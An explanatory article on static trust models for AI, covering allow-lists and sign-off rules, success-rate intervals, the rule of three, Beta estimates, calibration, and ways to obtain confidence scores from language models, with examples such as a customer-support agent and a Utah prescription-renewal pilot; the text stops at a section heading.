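# Static trust models for AI: judging reliability from rules, track records and calibrated confidence

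## What a static trust model is

In a static trust model, people decide before an AI system goes into use how far they will rely on its outputs, and they keep to that decision. For example, a firm might use an AI system to draft replies to customers. Each draft carries a confidence score from 0 to 1, which the firm reads as the chance that the draft is correct. Drafts that score above 0.9 go straight to the customer, and an employee checks the rest. The firm chooses the 0.9 threshold before launch and keeps it however the replies turn out.

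Such a policy can rest on a rule, a measured success rate, or a confidence score for each output. A rule might let the system answer questions about opening hours and forbid it to grant refunds, whatever its confidence score. A success rate comes from a trial. If employees found 94 of 100 trial answers about deliveries correct, the firm may let the system answer delivery questions and treat each answer as about 94% likely to be right. Only a confidence score, which is given for each output, lets the firm treat two delivery answers differently.

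Working systems tend to combine these. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov et al., 2026) describes one in use at the company T-Tech, where a language model works through support cases by clicking, filling in forms and writing messages. By rule, the model may take steps that don't affect the customer or the company, but critical actions, such as sending a message, at first need an operator's approval. Over one week, operators accepted 91.7% of proposed chat transfers but only 50.8% of proposed messages. A second model, the critic, then scores each critical action between 0 and 1, and the system executes the action only if the score reaches a threshold. The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, with no significant change in the quality of the outcome.

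### What "static" refers to

Under the 0.9 policy, the firm relies on some replies and not others, but the link between score and action stays fixed. Even if complaints reveal that 30 of the last 100 unchecked replies were wrong, the next reply with a score of 0.91 still goes out unchecked. The firm can retire the policy, run new tests and settle on 0.95, but the new policy is also a static model.

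T-Tech's system is not static in this sense, because its engineers set the initial threshold from past records and then keep adjusting it using a rolling estimate of how many of the approved actions operators would accept. The system would be static if they had kept the initial threshold.

"Static trust model" is a description, not a settled technical term, and researchers use "static" in two neighbouring ways. One comes from computational trust, a field that builds mathematical models of how far one software agent should count on another. Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016), in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy*, call models static if "they do not model the change in trust over time". One family in their review defines trust as the expected value of an agent's reliability B, given K past outcomes:

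T = E(B | O₁, …, O_K)

If K is fixed, T is constant. A firm that counts 90 good answers in 100 trial cases and keeps its trust value at 0.9 has a static model. If it kept counting and updated the value, the model would be dynamic, as in the testbed *CRiDiT* (2026), which revises a starting value taken from benchmarks. Leaving out such updates is a drawback because knowledge about an agent goes out of date, which is why *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (Lim, Kang and colleagues, 2021) lists waning with time among the basic properties of trust.

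The other use of "static" concerns users' trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 experiments that tried to bring users' trust into line with what a system can do. It classes a method as adaptive if the system responds when a user is currently relying on it too little or too much, and as static if it does not. A briefing on error rates that is the same for every user is static, and so is a live confidence display that appears regardless of what the user does. A static trust model can still have an adaptive interface. For example, a firm with a fixed threshold of 0.9 could also warn any employee who approves drafts without reading them.

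### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean an attitude, a behaviour or sometimes a quality of the thing trusted. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions are used in much later work, treats trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because intentions and circumstances come between them. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there isn't time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

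Lee and See give examples of both ways reliance goes wrong, which the human-factors literature calls misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

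Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy in a given scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario. Trustworthiness therefore depends on the purpose. An assistant that gets one answer in twenty wrong may be good enough for giving opening hours but unfit to quote the terms of a loan. Besides correct answers, the requirements can include things such as privacy or security.

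Of the three, a static trust model sets reliance. A threshold of 0.9 determines what the firm does with a draft but doesn't change its employees' attitudes. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance more sharply. In their account, people rely on inanimate objects, and "trust" properly applies only when people ascribe intentions to the other party and would feel betrayed if it failed. By that definition, "static reliance policy" would be a more precise name.

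"Calibration" also has two meanings. Lee and See use it for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. This trust calibration is a property of the user. Scores are calibrated when confidence matches how often the outputs are correct, so that 80% of outputs with confidence 0.8 are correct. Either kind of calibration can hold without the other. An employee who approves every draft without checking overtrusts the system even if its scores are perfectly calibrated. Another, who has learned that drafts marked 0.95 are right about four times in five and treats them accordingly, has well-calibrated trust in a system with badly calibrated scores.

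### From logits to a confidence score

Many confidence scores come from a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network used as a classifier first computes a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

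p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the firm's system sorts incoming messages into three classes before it replies, and one message produces the logits 3, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Refund | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| Account | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| Sum | | 23.80 | 1.000 |

The system picks "delivery", and the usual confidence score is the largest probability, here 0.844. That is below the policy's 0.9 threshold, so an employee looks at the message. If the top logit had been 4 instead of 3, the confidence would have been 0.936 and the message would have gone through. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. Its inverse gives the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which statisticians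 also call the logit of p. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2.

Language models apply the same function to every possible next word or word fragment. When a model has to choose from a list of options, the probabilities of the options can serve as confidence scores. *LoMASA* (2026), a system that helps sales staff prepare quotes, has a gate based on such scores. A small model makes a decision when its confidence is high and otherwise passes it to a larger model, which refers most of the decisions it receives to a person.

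Softmax turns any three numbers into positive values that add up to one, so the arithmetic alone does not connect 0.844 with how often such answers are right. Any connection comes from training. Networks commonly learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the true class falls. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that this penalty is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. This gives some reason to expect accurate probabilities, but the average is over all possible cases, and a network trains on a finite sample. Once it classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can lower the penalty further only by pushing its confidence towards 1. The paper reports that a 110-layer image classifier was far more confident than it was accurate,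 while the confidence of a much older 5-layer design roughly matched its accuracy.

Evidence since their finding is mixed. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites work in which newer image models, especially those without the convolutional layers that older designs used, were among the best calibrated. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, still describes modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated. In LoMASA, the option probabilities were well calibrated without any correction. A firm therefore has to measure the calibration of its own system, because it cannot infer it from the type of model it bought.

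### Confidence as a proxy, and what calibration requires

When a customer's message arrives, the firm cannot observe whether the draft reply is correct, so it uses the score as a proxy for correctness. It can check the score only on past cases, where someone has since established the right answer.

Even then, the record of what was right may be a proxy. The critic at T-Tech learned from operators' decisions to accept or reject proposed actions. Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 rejections and estimated that 37.2% of them reflected operators' preferences or optional steps. A high score from that critic therefore predicts that an operator will approve an action, which is close to, but not the same as, the action being correct.

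Calibration is the condition under which people can take the proxy at face value. Formally, for every confidence level c that the system produces,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

A model is calibrated if, among all its outputs with confidence c, the fraction that are correct is c. Given 100 predictions at 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. This condition applies to a collection of outputs, not to a single output, which is either right or wrong. In Lane's example, a prediction with confidence 0.7 misses the truth by 0.3 if it is correct and by 0.7 if it is not, so some error is unavoidable. Ten such predictions are still perfectly calibrated if seven are correct. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) points out that weather forecasters have long dealt with this: one dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain, but a long run of days with that forecast would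 if it rained on only half of them.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a constant score. If the firm's system is right 80% of the time and scores every draft 0.8, the formula holds exactly, but under the 0.9 policy every draft still goes to an employee. The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. A measured success rate applied to every answer is also a constant score, so a firm that wants to separate good answers from bad ones within a category needs more than that rate.

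### The top answer and the other classes

The formula above concerns only the answer the system gives. Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration, and distinguish it from multiclass calibration, which requires the whole list of probabilities to match the observed frequencies. For example, across all cases where the system predicts 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 for three classes, the classes must occur in those proportions. The two requirements are the same when there are only two classes, but multiclass calibration is much stronger when there are more.

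Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, show why the difference can matter. In one example, two classifiers in a self-driving car both give 0.9 to "no creature" for the same image, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". A check of only the top answer treats these outputs as identical, though the car might need to act differently on them. They also construct a classifier whose top probability is always 0.6 and whose top answer is right exactly 60% of the time. When it predicts 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, however, the true frequencies are 0.7, 0 and 0.3, so the class given a probability of 0.1 never occurs. This classifier also passes a check of each class separately, known as classwise calibration.

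Calibration of the top answer is the natural requirement for a gate that only sends or withholds an answer. A firm that also weighs the consequences of each possible wrong answer needs the other probabilities as well. Lane uses "top-label calibration" as another name for confidence calibration, but *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) reserves the term for a stricter condition, that confidence must match accuracy separately for each predicted class. If messages labelled "delivery" at 0.6 are right 80% of the time, and equally many labelled "refund" at 0.6 are right 40% of the time, the system meets the looser condition but fails the stricter one.

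### Training, calibration and test data

To check whether scores are calibrated, and to correct them if they are not, a developer needs labelled examples (past inputs with known right answers) split into three separate groups. The model learns from the training data. Its confidence on those examples is a poor guide because it has already been fitted to their answers. The developer therefore freezes the model and turns to a calibration set of examples it has not seen. The developer can use this set to fit a rescaling, a function that takes the model's scores and returns better ones. Berta and colleagues note that calibration sets are typically small, which is why the function has to be simple. The calibration set is also a sensible place to choose a threshold such as 0.9.

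The developer uses the test data only for the final measurement. If the developer fits the rescaling function and evaluates it on the same examples, it will look better than it is, because it has partly adapted to the quirks of that sample. Adjusting the threshold after seeing the test results and then testing again causes the same problem, because the test data have become a second calibration set.

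Guo and colleagues state the underlying assumption that all three groups come from the same distribution, meaning they have the same mix of cases and the same relation between inputs and right answers. A static trust model extends this assumption to the messages customers will send after launch, which belong to none of the three groups.

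## Setting trust by rules and past performance

Rules and measured success rates are the simplest basis for a static trust model, because neither needs a confidence score for each output.

### Rules

An allow-list names the tasks a system may perform. A sign-off rule requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. An accuracy rule admits a system only after it reaches a minimum test score. A pilot in Utah uses all three in some form. The company Doctronic runs an AI system there that renews prescriptions, under an agreement that temporarily waives some state regulations.

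The Utah Department of Commerce set out the allow-list in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board dated 21 April. The system may renew prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start new ones, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the list covers 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression.

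An allow-list depends on requests being sorted correctly and on those within a category carrying similar risk. Renewing a blood-pressure drug is routine unless the patient has developed a side effect, so the Utah rules require the system to screen for side effects and drug interactions and to pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. The rules therefore depend partly on the system's ability to recognise a complex case. People may also try to talk the system past its limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office judged harm to typical users unlikely and noted that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

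The sign-off rule changes in stages. In Phase One, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In Phase Two, physicians review each renewal soon after the system issues it, and in Phase Three they check a random sample. According to the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems, Phase One covers the first 250 patients and Phase Two the next 1,000. Reliance on the system is fixed within each phase, so each phase is a static trust model, but whether the next phase begins depends on the results of the current one.

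Eleven of the board's 14 members had asked the state to suspend the pilot, fearing that the system would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The department refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. A sign-off rule works only if the reviewer has the time and information to notice an error and doesn't simply approve whatever comes up. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, point to a practical limit in software development, where AI can generate code faster than people can review it.

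Rules are also specific to a system and a task. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which another company's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's system may not write initial prescriptions. The acne pilot also has three stages of physician review.

Utah's accuracy rule requires "consistent safety" in one phase before the next can start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report each month how often its system and the physicians agreed.

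A rule of this kind works only if the system in use is the one that passed the test. A consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy after it had passed controlled tests, without repeating the tests. In its next trial the vehicle, worth $5 million, veered off after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop.

### Estimating a success rate

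An accuracy rule needs a measured error rate, and so does a policy such as "treat these answers as about 94% likely to be right". To measure that rate, a firm must first decide what counts as an error. Doctronic reports agreement rates, which, like the operators' approvals at T-Tech, are only a proxy for correctness. It separates the rates for renewals the system accepted from those for renewals it denied, because wrongly renewing a drug and wrongly refusing one have different consequences. The company also grades disagreements by medical risk, and the cases reported in about the first three months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

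Next, the firm samples cases like those the system will handle. For customer messages, the firm draws at random from recent messages, including the misspelt and confusing ones. Employees who pick cases by hand tend to favour clear examples.

Then people label each output as correct or wrong. These labels are most useful when they come from someone other than the system's maker. Similarly, a telecoms architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues said that AI-written code should be checked by a different AI from the one that generated it, just as a programmer should not be the only tester of their own program.

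Finally, the firm computes the rate and an interval around it. If k of n outputs are correct, the estimated success rate is p = k/n. For samples of reasonable size, and rates not too close to 0 or 1, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose 710 of 1,000 answers are correct. The estimate is 71%, the standard error is 0.0143, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 74%. If the firm repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 71 correct answers out of 100, the interval would be wider, from 62% to 80%. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many labelled cases.

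The interval matters when a rule sets a minimum score. A system with 710 correct answers out of 1,000 passes a 70% minimum if the rule applies only to the estimate, but fails if the lower end of the interval must be at least 70%. The second rule is stricter and gives the developer a reason to run a larger test.

### When a test finds no errors

The formula fails for a system that makes no errors in its trial. With p = 1, the interval has zero width, as if the firm had proved the system perfect. The firm can instead find the highest true error rate e that would still leave a 5% chance of a trial without errors. The chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three.

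After 300 cases without an error, the firm can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. A system that gets one case in a hundred wrong would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 cases. By the same calculation, if physicians in Utah's pilot found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, that limit would fall to 0.24%.

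For very rare failures, testing alone becomes impractical. An architect of driver-assistance software told Bosch and colleagues that he aims for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. By the same rule, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years for a fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night. The architect wants to gather evidence across the next four or five software releases, but hours driven on one release are evidence about the next only to the extent that the two behave alike.

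### From counts to a fixed trust value

A Beta distribution turns the same counts into a trust value. It is a curve over all possible success rates p from 0 to 1, with a height proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

and a mean of a/(a + b). A common starting point is a = b = 1, which treats every success rate as equally plausible. Each success then adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. After s successes and f failures, the estimate is

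(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

Nine successes in ten trials give a = 10 and b = 2. The estimate is 83%, a little below the raw 90%, and 95% of the distribution lies between 59% and 98%. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the estimate is 89.9% and the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. The starting values matter only when data are scarce. The earlier 710 correct answers give 711/1,002, or 71.0%.

The review by Abbass and colleagues defines trust as the expected reliability given past outcomes, and this is one way to compute it. Suppose the system then goes into use and gets only 40 of its next 100 answers correct. A firm that kept counting would lower its estimate to 751/1,102, or 68.1%, while one that froze the distribution at launch would keep its estimate of 71.0% and the narrow interval around it.

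### When an average misleads

A success rate describes a mixture of cases. If a system is right on 99% of easy questions and 79% of hard ones, and 80% of questions are easy, its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.95

If easy and hard questions later become equally common, accuracy falls to 89%:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.89

The error rate has more than doubled, from 5% to 11%, although the system answers each kind of question as well as before. The interval around the original 95% doesn't account for this change, because it covers only random variation in sampling from the original mix. Even with a constant mix, the average is a poor estimate of the system's accuracy on any one question. A customer with a hard question has a 21% chance of getting a wrong answer.

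The remedy is to report a rate for each kind of case and recombine the rates whenever the mix changes. But splitting the data more finely leaves less in each group, which makes each rate less certain. If a sample of 1,000 includes 200 hard questions, 158 correct answers to those give the 79% above, with an interval from about 73% to 85%. If Utah's 250 Phase One patients are spread over all 192 drugs, there is little more than one patient per drug, so even a perfect overall record would provide almost no evidence about most of them.

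### Leaked questions and unrepresentative tests

Firms often buy a model that comes with a benchmark score, which saves them the work of sampling and labelling. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually public, and its questions or answers can end up in a language model's training text. This is called test-set contamination, and the model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out.

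Suppose a model gets 710 of 1,000 benchmark questions right, but 300 of the questions had leaked and it answered all of those correctly. It got 410 of the other 700 right, or 59%. The reported 71% and its whole interval of 68% to 74% are therefore far above the accuracy to expect on new questions. Adding more questions from the same leaked source would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A firm can guard against this by writing its own questions, keeping them private and replacing them once it has used them to choose or adjust a model.

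Even a clean benchmark may test different work from the task a system is intended for. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction central to its scale for how well developers know a system's performance. At level 2, they know its performance on at least one task similar to the intended one. Level 3 requires systematic evaluation on the intended task, with an estimate of uncertainty, and level 4 also requires measuring how well people do their own work with the system. A system can reach a high level even if it performs poorly, because the scale rates only how well developers know its performance. Similarly, a benchmark score on a similar task puts a system at level 2 however high the score is.

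A model's accuracy on a test set can be far from its accuracy on other cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) built four models to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The models scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on a test set of 500 people. The researchers then chose 40 other cases on which all four models made identical predictions, 80% of them correct. Because they selected these cases deliberately, the result does not show how often such gaps arise by chance.

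### How people respond to accuracy figures

Yin and colleagues designed those cases to learn how laypeople use a model's stated accuracy (measured in a test) once they also know its observed accuracy (the success rate they see in use). The 1,994 participants made their own predictions, saw the model's, and could then revise their own. Higher stated accuracy made them trust the model more. This effect shrank after they learned how the model had done on the first 20 cases, and it nearly vanished when that observed accuracy was only 55%.

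A still earlier result suggests that merely showing an accuracy figure can increase trust. In the deception-detection experiments in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted a model's predictions more when they saw an accuracy figure, even one of 50%. Explaining the figure in terms of frequencies almost removed this effect.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added a confidence score to each prediction and repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. After 20 cases, participants learned that the model had got 55% or 95% of them right, then worked through 20 more. The researchers measured how often people who initially disagreed with the model switched to its answer. In the second half, observed accuracy affected switching by 0.75 standard deviations,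 compared with 0.19 for stated accuracy. Confidence scores had no reliable effect on switching, though they did change how likely people thought the model was to be right.

Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy, which weakens the case for favouring observed accuracy. The exact 95% interval is 32% to 77% for 11 correct out of 20 and 75% to nearly 100% for 19 out of 20, so the two overlap slightly. In the second half, every participant saw the same 20 predictions, 16 of which were correct. People who had seen the model do well therefore treated identical advice differently from people who had seen it do badly. Rechkemmer and Yin themselves describe the heavy reliance on a small number of trials as potentially irrational.

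These studies used models that gave a yes-or-no prediction. Later research on conversational AI suggests that people may not learn a system's accuracy from use at all unless someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with language models that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed always-right models 67% of the time and always-wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed them 38% and 48% of the time, respectively. Reliance started high and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes. Under sign-off rules, too, a reviewer who never learns which approvals were mistaken has little chance of noticing that a system is unreliable.

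Telling people how accurate a system is does not guarantee that they will use that information well either. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the system's answers. Many apparently kept their own wrong answers when the system's were right. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), general information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered trust among the 500 participants, but it did not make them more confident in deciding when to rely on the models.

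### One rate for every output

An accuracy rate is difficult to use for setting trust, partly because it doesn't show which outputs are wrong. A development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines described this to Bosch and colleagues as an "8 out of 10 correct" problem.

This limits how many errors a firm can catch in the time it has for checking. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 290 of them wrong, and employees have time to check 290. If they know only the 71% success rate, they can do no better than check at random, and they will find about 84 of the errors. The other 206 or so will go to customers. To find more with the same effort, the firm needs a score that discriminates, at least partly, between right and wrong answers.

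## Choosing a confidence score

Several numbers can serve as the confidence score for the same answer, and they often conflict. They also differ in cost and in the access they require, so a firm that rents a model and sees only its text can't use some of them.

| Score | How a developer obtains it | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | Read a classifier's largest class probability | Class probabilities | None |
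| Answer-token probability | Multiply the probabilities of the words in the answer | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Ask the model if its answer is true and read the probability of "true" | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Verbalized confidence | Ask the model for a number | Text only | A few words |
| Agreement among samples | Generate several answers and count how many agree | Text only | Several full answers |
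| Verifier's score | Have another model or program check the answer | Text, plus labelled data or a reference source | Depends on the check |
| Probe | Train a small model on the large model's internal activity | The model's internals and labelled data | Almost none after training |

### Reading the model's own probabilities

The scores that take the least computation are by-products of work the model already does. A classifier computes softmax probabilities to choose its answer, so using the largest as the confidence score takes almost no extra computation, but this works only when the set of possible answers is fixed.

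A language model writes its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and gives each token a probability. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the natural extension of classifier confidence to text is the product of these probabilities. For a question x and an answer y of T tokens, it is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

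The probability a model assigns to a reply is the chance that it writes exactly that text, not the chance that the answer is right. The two differ partly because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the model has five possible replies.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Wednesday" | 0.30 |
| "Tuesday" | 0.25 |
| "On Tuesday" | 0.20 |
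| "It arrives Tuesday" | 0.15 |
| "On Wednesday" | 0.10 |

The most probable single reply is "Wednesday", at 0.30, but the replies that name Tuesday in various wordings have a total probability of 0.60. That 0.60 is the chance that the model will name Tuesday, not the chance that the parcel will arrive then.

Length distorts the product too, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer scores 0.60 and a 50-token answer 0.08, though the longer one may be just as correct. Developers often correct for this by taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.95 in both cases. But the result is a geometric mean, so it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In a 50-token reply where the delivery date has a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99, the corrected score is 0.97.

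Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems because the answer is a single letter, but the letter's probability still depends on the text before it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models reason step by step before choosing an option. Once a model had written that the answer should be C, the probability of the final letter C largely reflected that sentence. The researchers also could not get token probabilities from OpenAI's o3, or usable ones from DeepSeek's models.

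### Asking the model

A developer obtains the score known as P(True) by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability of the token for "true". This removes the problem of wording, because "Tuesday" and "On Tuesday" are true under the same conditions. The method still requires access to token probabilities and a second query.

Verbalized confidence needs neither. In the benchmark *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model is prompted to give an answer and a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100, where 25 means a random guess among four options. Both come in the same reply, so the score adds only a few tokens.

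These numbers tend to be coarse. In one test by Michael and colleagues, chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did so in 61.1%. If a model states only multiples of 5%, thresholds of 0.91 and 0.94 have the same effect.

Stated confidence can also be almost uninformative. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long responses, mainly to science and mathematics questions, from up to 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models tended to give the same few confidence values, mostly high ones. Among instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests), stated confidence did not correlate with accuracy. Some reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly OpenAI's gpt-oss family on the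 harder questions.

### Comparing repeated answers

A developer can run the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence score, instead of asking the model for a number. If eight of ten replies name Tuesday, in whatever wording, Tuesday gets a score of 0.8. Software can easily extract and compare numerical answers, but for free text the developer usually needs another model to judge whether two replies mean the same thing.

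Müller and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and compared agreement among the responses with verbalized confidence, P(True) and a token-based score that accounts for meaning. Only agreement was well calibrated.

It also takes the most computation of the four. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the average response was 2,403 tokens long, so ten responses take about 24,000 tokens. Even ten samples give only a rough score. If a model answers "Tuesday" 80% of the time in the long run, it will give that answer at least nine times in 38% of sets of ten samples, and pass a 0.9 threshold by luck.

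If a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, its answers will agree, so agreement can't reveal every error. How much this matters depends on the task. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) found that when models gave wrong formulas for rare compounds, the eight samples usually differed, and low agreement flagged 86% of those errors. They had expected the models to repeat the same wrong formula. For formation energies, a measure of how stable a compound is, the values scattered even when the model's main answer was correct, and low agreement flagged 94% of the correct answers from one model, Claude Sonnet 5.

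### Checking against something outside the model

A verifier is a separate model or program that scores the answer. T-Tech's critic, for example, is a verifier trained on operators' past decisions. A second language model can also judge the answer without any training, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes.

Polat and colleagues built a verifier that relies mostly on databases. It extracts each checkable claim from an answer, such as a molecular formula, and compares it with reference sources like PubChem. The confidence score is the fraction of checked claims that pass. In a test on four models with 528 prompts, the score's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' verbalized confidence. Rescaling the verifier's score with a held-out half of the data lowered its ECE to 0.060, though rescaling might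 have helped the verbalized scores too.

A database check also supplies the right value. When the system passed that value back to the model, the error rate among the formulas the model gave fell from 22% to 4%.

The check covers only claims that the program can read and the database contains. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote formulas with subscript characters that the program could not parse, so the check caught almost none of its errors. The database can also be the wrong reference. In a simpler check of band gaps, an electrical property of materials, the program flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database held theoretical values, which tend to be lower. The score is also crude for short answers, since an answer with one checkable claim can score only 0 or 1.

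### One answer or the model's success rate

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A confidence score can therefore have either of two targets. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration, where the target is whether one particular answer is correct, from capability calibration, where the target is the model's success rate on the question over many attempts.

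Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of attempts. The ideal capability score is 0.7, while the ideal response score is 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. Now suppose the model scores itself 0.9 every time. Measured against single attempts, the average squared error is

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

Of this, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 is the variance in correctness from one attempt to the next, which no fixed score for the question could remove. The other 0.04 is (0.9 − 0.7)², the squared error against the success rate. Yang and colleagues prove that the relation holds in general:

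capability error = expected response error − variance of correctness

When a gate sends or withholds a finished draft, the relevant question is whether that draft is correct. The success rate matters when a firm must make a decision before any draft exists, such as whether to send the question to a more expensive model or how many attempts to pay for. With a success rate of 0.7, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. A firm that saw a single attempt fail and estimated the success rate as 0 would wrongly conclude that more attempts were useless.

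Yang and colleagues tested scores that estimate a model's success rate on a question, using three open-weight models and seven sets of questions. They ran each question 100 times to estimate the true rate, and obtained the scores from the question alone. The scores included stated confidence, a version of P(True) that asks whether the model can answer, and predictions from trained probes. A probe is a simple linear model that predicts success from the language model's internal activity as it reads the question, and running it takes less compute than generating one token. The next table gives the mean squared error (the Brier score, where lower is better) on the trivia set TriviaQA.

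| Score | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number from 0 to 1 | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| P(True) | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

The probe had the lowest error for all three models here, helped by training on labelled questions, which the other scores didn't use. But for gpt-oss-20b, plain verbalized confidence beat the probe on five of the seven sets. For Qwen3-8B, verbalized confidence did worse than random numbers on three sets. A firm therefore can't assume that the best score for one model will be the best for another.

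### Tests of stated confidence

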